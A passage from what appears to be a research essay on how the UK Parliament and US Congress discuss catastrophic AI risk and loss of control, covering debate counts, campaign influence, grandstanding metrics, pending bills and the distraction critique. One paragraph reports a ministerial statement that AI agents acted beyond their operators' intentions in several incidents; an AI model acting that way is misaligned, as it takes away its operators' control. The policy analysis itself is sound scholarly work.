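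The share is much higher than in Westminster Hall, but the subjects were different. Mohamed's motion referred only to "AI safety", which is broad enough to cover deepfakes and homework, while Fairfax's question was specifically about AI that evades human control.

Some peers still turned to other concerns. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a peer outside the parties), agreed that AI more powerful than its creators was a fundamental question, but argued that the country was already losing control by depending on American companies, citing a £240 million defence contract with the software company Palantir. In her view, AI will evade control because people have designed systems for which nobody is responsible. Her argument is hard to code because a state that can't leave a supplier has lost control, but usually of a contract rather than an AI system. Baroness Bennett, a Green, doubted that chatbot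 technology would ever reach human-level intelligence. She was more worried about relying on AI for things like flood warnings when a power cut could disable it.

The 26 January question on superintelligence was mostly about regulation. Hansard shows that only one of the six peers who asked questions, Lord Hunt of Labour, named a catastrophe, quoting the AI Security Institute's warning of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Lord St John asked about economic and labour market risks, but Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that the institute was tracking abilities that would test the limits of human control.

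Hunt opened a longer debate on 29 January by asking for an international moratorium on superintelligence. In the Hansard (2026) record, almost all the speakers accepted that the danger was serious, but the ten non-ministers split evenly over the remedy. Hunt, Foster, Clement-Jones, Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium or prohibition. The other five thought it unworkable, unwise or not yet achievable.

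The speakers disagreed mainly about whether countries could check on one another. Lord Markham, a Conservative, pointed out that North Korea got nuclear weapons even though they need enormous facilities that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would be much easier to hide and that the first to build it would probably win everything, so a one-sided pause would worry him more than carrying on. Hunt had already countered this kind of argument by listing arms control treaties that countries had agreed in equally tense times, including the Chemical Weapons Convention. Baroness Neville-Jones, another Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president.

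All this counts as concern. Markham's speech is included because he treated the danger as real. A study that recorded only support for a moratorium would have found half as much concern.

The remaining two of the five are questions recorded in Hansard. On 22 January, Lord Pitkeathley asked how ready the country was for AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive, and Lord Leong answered for the government that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. In their replies to the two January debates, Leong and Lloyd both talked about keeping AI under human control, but neither used the word "extinction", even though Foster had asked the government to formally acknowledge the extinction risk.

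### What campaigning does to a count

Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, for helping him prepare his speech. Ritchie cited the group's briefings in the same debate. Three weeks later, Hunt and Foster also thanked ControlAI, and Clement-Jones said more than 100 parliamentarians from different parties backed its UK campaign. In December, Mohamed had thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, and urged MPs to read its briefing. Russell noticed people from ControlAI in the public gallery.

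Such campaigns can raise a count by persuading a member to ask for a debate, which then produces a dozen speeches. Foster said that two debates within a month showed how much concern was growing, but ControlAI had helped the peer who opened each one. Campaigns can also supply the same quotations to many speakers, and a keyword search would count each repetition as a new warning. Fairfax, Goldsmith and Ritchie all cited the 2023 statement on extinction, and Cass said she could leave out some of her quotes because other peers had already used them.

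But members who read out supplied words still choose to say them. Fairfax, who called for a ban, said he had been interested in the subject all his life and had first spoken about it as a peer in his twenties, after reading a book called *The Silicon Idol*. Members also take briefings from many kinds of organisation. Baroness Browning and Clement-Jones both used material from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, and the House of Lords Library prepared a neutral briefing for the debate. It would be odd to discount a speech because a campaigner helped with it but accept one that an industry body had helped with.

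This reply is convincing on whether a speech counts as concern. If a peer tells Parliament that AI may kill everyone, that is the peer's public position, no matter who drafted the speech. The reply is less convincing on frequency. A rise from one debate to five may mean that more members are worried, but it may also mean that the same number are worried and now have help.

Researchers can partly address this by counting people as well as speeches. At the Lords sessions of 8, 26 and 29 January, 22 peers who were not ministers made 28 contributions, and Clement-Jones spoke at all three. Researchers can also report the result with and without speakers who acknowledged a campaign's help. In the 8 January debate, leaving out Fairfax and Ritchie lowers the share who expressed concern from seven of 13 (54 percent) to five of 11 (45 percent), and leaving out Foster as well lowers it to four of ten.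 This suggests that campaigners did more to bring about the debate than to determine what most people said. But some members may have had help and not mentioned it, so the adjusted figure could still be too high.

Committee evidence is harder for campaigners to influence, because the committee chooses the inquiry and the witnesses, but they can still do it. For example, Swayne's question in December came from a book that arrived in the post.

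Language models also make changes in word use harder to interpret. A study published in 2026 detected AI-written paragraphs in more than 15 percent of UK parliamentary motions. This doesn't show that members read out AI-written speeches, and a member can ask a chatbot for a draft without any campaign being involved. But if many offices use the same few models, their texts may start to share phrases. A rise in a word such as "existential" could then reflect the models' usual wording more than the members' fears. Coding passages by meaning gives some protection against this.

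### Later in 2026

By September the subject had moved beyond backbench debates. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to the Commons on 7 September, Narayan (2026) said that AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended in several incidents over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported such incidents. He also cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had been doubling every five months. He had not mentioned superintelligence in December, but now, as a minister attending Cabinet, he wrote that people's ability to control these systems must keep up with what the systems can do. This is at least a borderline case of concern about loss of control, but written statements should be listed separately because they are neither evidence nor debate.

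*Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported on 26 October that Lake would ask that evening for limits on superintelligence and an international agreement. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) also announced a debate, so a researcher working from the news could count one debate or two. The word "first" is also debatable, because Lake had asked for a ban on superintelligence in Westminster Hall the previous December. Researchers should therefore count debates from Hansard rather than from announcements.

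### Does the UK trend match the American one?

The UK record partly matches that of Congress, where talk of loss of control seems to have been highest in 2023 and the autumn of 2026. The UK was also active in both periods. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported in September that legislators in both countries had bills to ban superintelligence, and the summer's incidents clearly affected both.

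The winter of 2025–26 doesn't fit, however. MPs and peers talked about extinction openly and repeatedly in December and January, at least five months before the incidents that helped to put loss of control at the centre of a Senate hearing. They were still using the word after it seems to have become less common at congressional hearings.

Some of that difference comes from comparing debates with hearings. The fair American counterpart to a Lords debate is a speech on the floor of the House or Senate. The two countries look more alike on committee evidence alone. British committees heard about catastrophe in 2023 as one risk among several, and in 2025 the human rights committee heard a great deal about it, especially from one witness. The general election of July 2024 also interrupted committee work, which would partly explain a low British count for that year.

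A research group in Helsinki has studied UK parliamentary debates about AI from 2015 to 2022, a period that ends almost exactly when ChatGPT came out. Recoding those debates with the eight-subject codebook would provide a longer baseline and show whether peers such as Fairfax were lone voices before then. Parliament had shown some earlier interest in where AI might lead. Clement-Jones recalled that, eight years before the January debates, a Lords committee had recommended that the country settle the ethics of AI in advance, as Mary Warnock's inquiry had done for embryo research in the 1980s.

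For now, the belief that concern peaked in 2023 and then faded fits British debates less well than American hearings. Campaigners probably account for some of the difference in how often catastrophic risk came up, but several members who spoke were worried about it even though they rejected the campaigners' main demand.

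## What does talk at hearings reveal about political priorities?

Raja Krishnamoorthi showed the China committee a film clip about rogue machines in June 2025. He may have been worried about losing control of AI, responding to the written testimony's discussion of superintelligence, or hoping that the clip would spread online. A count of warnings does not distinguish between these motives, but each suggests something different about what he would do next, which researchers can test.

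A member who cares about catastrophic risk from AI is likely to raise it whoever is on the panel, and to work on bills about it. A member who is reacting to witnesses, the committee's remit or recent events is likely to lose interest when those change. A member who is performing is likely to raise the risk most when there is an audience and little chance of passing a law.

Nathaniel Moran's record fits the first description. At the same hearing, he asked about AI systems that do their own research. By August 2026 he had introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous incidents and had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, according to the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a list of selected bills kept by the law firm Steptoe. Lori Trahan's record shows the risk of reading too much into one statement. She raised none of the four catastrophic subjects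 in her opening remarks in May 2025, but 14 months later she was a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, which deals with catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. She may have cared about the subject all along, or the events of 2026 may have changed her mind.

Hiray and colleagues suggest that hearings can indicate where legislation is heading, and cite research that uses legislators' speeches to predict their votes. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because most votes in Congress follow party lines. Software that learned only to tell Republicans from Democrats would predict many votes correctly without identifying any legislator's priorities.

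### How researchers measure grandstanding

Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, measures grandstanding at hearings. A statement counts as grandstanding if it praises or denounces a person or institution, takes a position on a policy on subjective grounds, or asks a question meant to embarrass a witness. The opposite is a statement that describes a situation objectively or asks for facts or expert opinion.

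Park took 3,000 paragraphs from House hearings and showed them in pairs to 169 online workers, who chose the one that sounded more like grandstanding. Each paragraph appeared in 20 comparisons. A statistical model then turned the choices into scores:

probability of choosing B over A = e^(r(b − a)) / (1 + e^(r(b − a)))

Here a and b are the strength of grandstanding in each paragraph, and r is the worker's reliability. If b is one point higher than a, a worker with an r of 1 chooses B about 73 percent of the time, while a worker with an r of 0 is guessing. Park trained software on these scores and used it to rate more than a million statements by House members from 1997 to 2016, on a scale from 0 to 100. On 300 paragraphs held back for checking, the software's scores correlated at 0.70 with the workers' scores. The software's scores are good enough for comparing large groups but unreliable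 for a single remark.

Members who grandstanded more than usual in one Congress tended to do better at the next election. Each extra point on the grandstanding score went with 0.07 percentage points more of the vote, which Park compares to almost three more television advertisements. A fairly typical change in a member's average score, about four points, would correspond to 0.3 percentage points. Organised donors did not respond to grandstanding and rewarded effective lawmaking instead. These are correlations, so the speeches may not have won the votes, but they suggest that even a speech made purely for show reveals what a member thinks voters want to hear.

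How much members grandstand depends on their circumstances as well as their personality. Park found in *When Do Politicians Grandstand* that the same member scored 0.6 points higher on grandstanding in the minority than in the majority under divided government, and 1.3 points higher when one party controlled both the House and the White House. Democrats have been in the minority under one-party control since January 2025. Some of their louder alarm about AI could therefore come from having few other ways to influence policy, though the effect is too small to explain much of it.

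Members also grandstanded more on committees that deal with foreign affairs and national security, where the president has most of the power. The China committee is too new to be in the data, but it covers similar ground and cannot send bills to the House floor. This research therefore suggests that grandstanding is likely there, and some of the strongest warnings of 2025 came from that committee.

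Other findings suggest the opposite for AI. In *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024) report that hearings on science and technology had the lowest average grandstanding scores of any subject. Hearings about a problem scored 0.65 points higher than those about a proposed solution, and 1.4 points higher than those about how existing policy was working. If AI hearings follow this pattern, members should grandstand less as Congress turns to particular bills, even if the witnesses stay the same.

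The grandstanding score cannot distinguish sincere warnings from insincere ones. Krishnamoorthi announced a bill during his opening statement, which counts as taking a position, so he would score highly even if his worry about AI was sincere. John Kennedy's 2023 question about what to do if someone used AI to kill everyone would probably score low, because he was asking experts for their opinion. The score also cannot show what share of all talk is grandstanding, since it only ranks statements against one another.

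A measure of grandstanding would still be worth adding to a study of AI hearings. *C-QUERI*, the dataset that Rudra and colleagues built partly to help researchers tell real deliberation from partisan signalling, ends too early to cover them. But *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) contains nearly the same instructions for coding grandstanding, for use with language models, plus a category for procedural remarks. A model could apply them to recent transcripts, as long as people checked a sample. If members who warned about extinction grandstanded no more than members who talked about jobs, it would be harder to dismiss their warnings as posturing.

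### Tracing testimony into bills

A more demanding test is whether talk at a hearing changes the text of a law. *Using Ideas As My Maps* (Lerner, 2017) looked for wording that passed from testimony into four major financial bills, including the Dodd-Frank Act that followed the 2008 crisis. This method works when a bill repeats a witness's language, but it can miss an idea that staff have reworded.

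In *From Debate to Statute*, Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026) use a language model to look for shared ideas as well. They compare a bill before and after committee work, group the edits into policy changes, and find the testimony relevant to each change. The model scores that testimony from 0 to 3 on how early it raised the issue, how much it added and how closely it matches the new text.

Researchers used a model to compare hearing testimony with changes to a 2017 bill about nuclear waste. Testimony matched the technical changes but not the symbolic or organisational ones, and the matches usually reflected how a witness described the problem rather than the witness's exact words. The researchers take this as evidence that committees gather information and deliberate, and against the view that members merely take positions. However, they studied only one bill and one hearing, and have yet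 to validate the model's scores systematically. A match also doesn't prove influence, because the witness and the drafter may both have got the idea from somewhere else.

The method needs two versions of a bill, so researchers cannot yet use it on one that has not changed since its introduction. They could use Lerner's approach to compare the FRONTIER Act with earlier hearings, such as those of July 2023 and September 2024, and see whether the bill repeats any witness's proposals.

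### When silence misleads

People at a hearing may be thinking about superintelligence even if the transcript never mentions it. In the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, Max Tegmark said he had tried to bring the subject up at the second of Chuck Schumer's closed forums in 2023, but a fellow speaker recommended not addressing it there. This is one person's account, and he campaigns on the issue. The forum was about "transformative innovation", so the other speaker may have thought the subject was off topic. Either way, how much Tegmark said about superintelligence that day was a very poor guide to his priorities.

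Witnesses may also play down a danger they discuss. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the video of the June 2025 hearing, argued that Jack Clark of Anthropic said many helpful things but repeatedly passed up chances to tell members how serious the situation was. For example, when asked whether outside checks on AI companies should be compulsory, Clark replied that it was too early to say and that the tests had to come first. Mowshowitz thought he should have said yes. He also complained that Clark talked about jobs as if Anthropic's chief executive had not predicted the automation of half of entry-level white-collar work within five years.

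This is one observer's opinion, and Mowshowitz has strong views about the danger. Clark may have believed what he said, since it is reasonable to want a test to work before requiring it. He had also warned of catastrophe in his opening statement.

Researchers can look for this kind of restraint without guessing at motives. They could list each witness's warnings about catastrophe in speeches, interviews and articles from the previous year, then check which ones the witness repeated to the committee. A witness might leave one out because of the five-minute limit or because the hearing was about something else. But if company witnesses left out far more than academics on the same panels, that would be evidence of self-censorship. It would also mean that counting their warnings at hearings understated their concern.

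### When talk goes nowhere

Talk can exaggerate priorities too. Gold and Wu (September 2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the leaders of AI companies suddenly seemed to agree on regulation, but Congress did not. House Speaker Mike Johnson preferred a "partnership" with the companies. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and said the result might let the industry police itself.

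Some senators doubted that alarm about AI would lead Congress to act. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Democrat Mark Warner: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Republican Rick Scott pointed out that Congress had not managed to pass a budget. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but there was little follow-up.

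Steptoe's tracker allows a rough comparison between talk and legislation. The tracker lists only some bills, and only some of those appear below, so they show how far particular proposals had got by 3 August 2026 but not how many there were.

| Bill | Subject | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Sexual images published without consent | Became law, May 2025 |
| KIDS Act | Children's safety online, including chatbots | Passed the House, June 2026 |
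| DEFIANCE Act | Lawsuits over sexual deepfakes | Passed the Senate, January 2026 |
| AI for Main Street Act | Helping small businesses use AI | Passed the House, January 2026 |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act | Yearly reports on terrorists' use of AI | Passed the House, November 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Exports of advanced chips to countries of concern | Introduced |
| AI Civil Rights Act | Bias and discrimination | Introduced |
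| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Reporting of layoffs linked to AI | Introduced |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutting down dangerous models | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk from the most advanced models | Introduced |

The last bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. It would also stop states from imposing their own new requirements that developers disclose such risks.

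The gap between talk and law isn't unique to catastrophic risk. The race with China came up constantly at hearings, yet the chip export bill had got no further than the bills on catastrophe. Judged only by the laws it passed, Congress would seem to have cared most about sexual images, which are not among the eight subjects in the codebook. Narrow bills that protect obvious victims may be easier to pass than bills that divide an industry or cost it a lot of money.

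Most bills fail anyway. From 2001 to 2015, members of Congress introduced nearly 70,000 bills, and 2,513 of them, or about 3.6 percent, became law (Nay 2016, *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*). If each of four bills on catastrophic risk had that chance, the probability that none passed would be 86 percent. The FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills were also very new. The House numbers bills in order of introduction, and these two have some of the highest numbers in the tracker.

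Committee votes, amendments and new co-sponsors would be fairer signs of priority than the final passage of a bill, because they take some of members' time or political capital and happen more often. A member who warns about loss of control at three hearings but never sponsors a bill, offers an amendment or asks for a vote probably has other priorities.

### Does talk of extinction help AI companies?

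Some critics think talk of extinction does damage by drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making. He compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which in the 1950s responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. In his view, AI executives instead point to huge future dangers, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built.

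His main example is the EU, which was negotiating its AI Act in 2023 when executives and others signed open letters about extinction and losing control of civilisation. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. This order of events fits his argument but doesn't prove it, since she may have wanted a weaker law for economic reasons. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who have asked legislators for strict regulation, also signed the first letter.

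According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the argument into steps. On their account, critics claim that talk of existential risk has four effects:

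- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets executives dominate the policy debate while they ask for self-regulation;
- it helps companies frame the debate around future risks;
- it leads politicians to write proposals about future AI.

Critics claim that these effects distract from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of existential risk does, and more money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Executives are prominent among those warning of existential risk, but many academics and others with no stake in the companies have given the same warnings. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute,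 which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns on these dangers. The objection about cause is still fair, and critics have not yet answered it with data.

Experiments on the public also count against the simplest version of the argument that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made them more worried about it but no less worried about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Senators face a trade-off that survey respondents don't, because a five-minute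 round of questions used on extinction can't also be used on bias.

People who think the danger is real also reply that companies have fought rules aimed at it, which would be odd if they wanted legislators to concentrate on catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Sam Altman opposed making companies get approval before releasing models. Tegmark said in 2023 that lobbyists were using China to steer the debate about regulation.

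That reply doesn't settle the matter, because a company risks little by issuing warnings until someone proposes a binding rule. It could welcome discussion of the danger and still oppose legislation, and Kayser-Bril's complaint about voluntary rules suggests he would expect this. Companies also disagree with one another, as they did over the Senate Commerce talks, so it is risky to assume that the industry has a single strategy.

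### What hearings could add to the dispute

In a first check using the tracker, lawmakers concerned about catastrophe do not seem to have given up on present harms. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who led the warnings in the Senate, also sponsored a bill to protect children from chatbots, and Hawley backed bills on layoffs and on companies' liability for harm. Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, had a bill on AI fraud. Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, had one on companies that use personal data to set prices. It is impossible to know, though, what else they would have done with the time they spent on catastrophic risk.

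If talk of catastrophe mainly serves AI companies, their witnesses should raise it more than independent researchers do, but the evidence so far is mixed. Leach found industry themes throughout the early Senate hearings, but former employees and academics gave many of the strongest warnings. Stan reported that no one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak at Bernie Sanders's private briefing in September 2026.

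Coders could also record what company witnesses ask for right after a warning. Dario Amodei's 2023 request for compulsory testing, for example, is hard to explain as a way of avoiding regulation. A witness who warned of extinction and then recommended voluntary standards would fit the critics' account much better. Coders would learn even more by checking whether the company later supported or opposed a bill containing what its witness requested.

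The strongest test would compare hearings held while a committee is considering a costly bill on discrimination or privacy with hearings held at other times. If company witnesses brought up extinction more often when such a bill was pending, and members then asked fewer questions about the bill, the critics would have good evidence of distraction. If the warnings instead followed new research or incidents, whether or not such a bill was pending, concern about the danger would be the better explanation.
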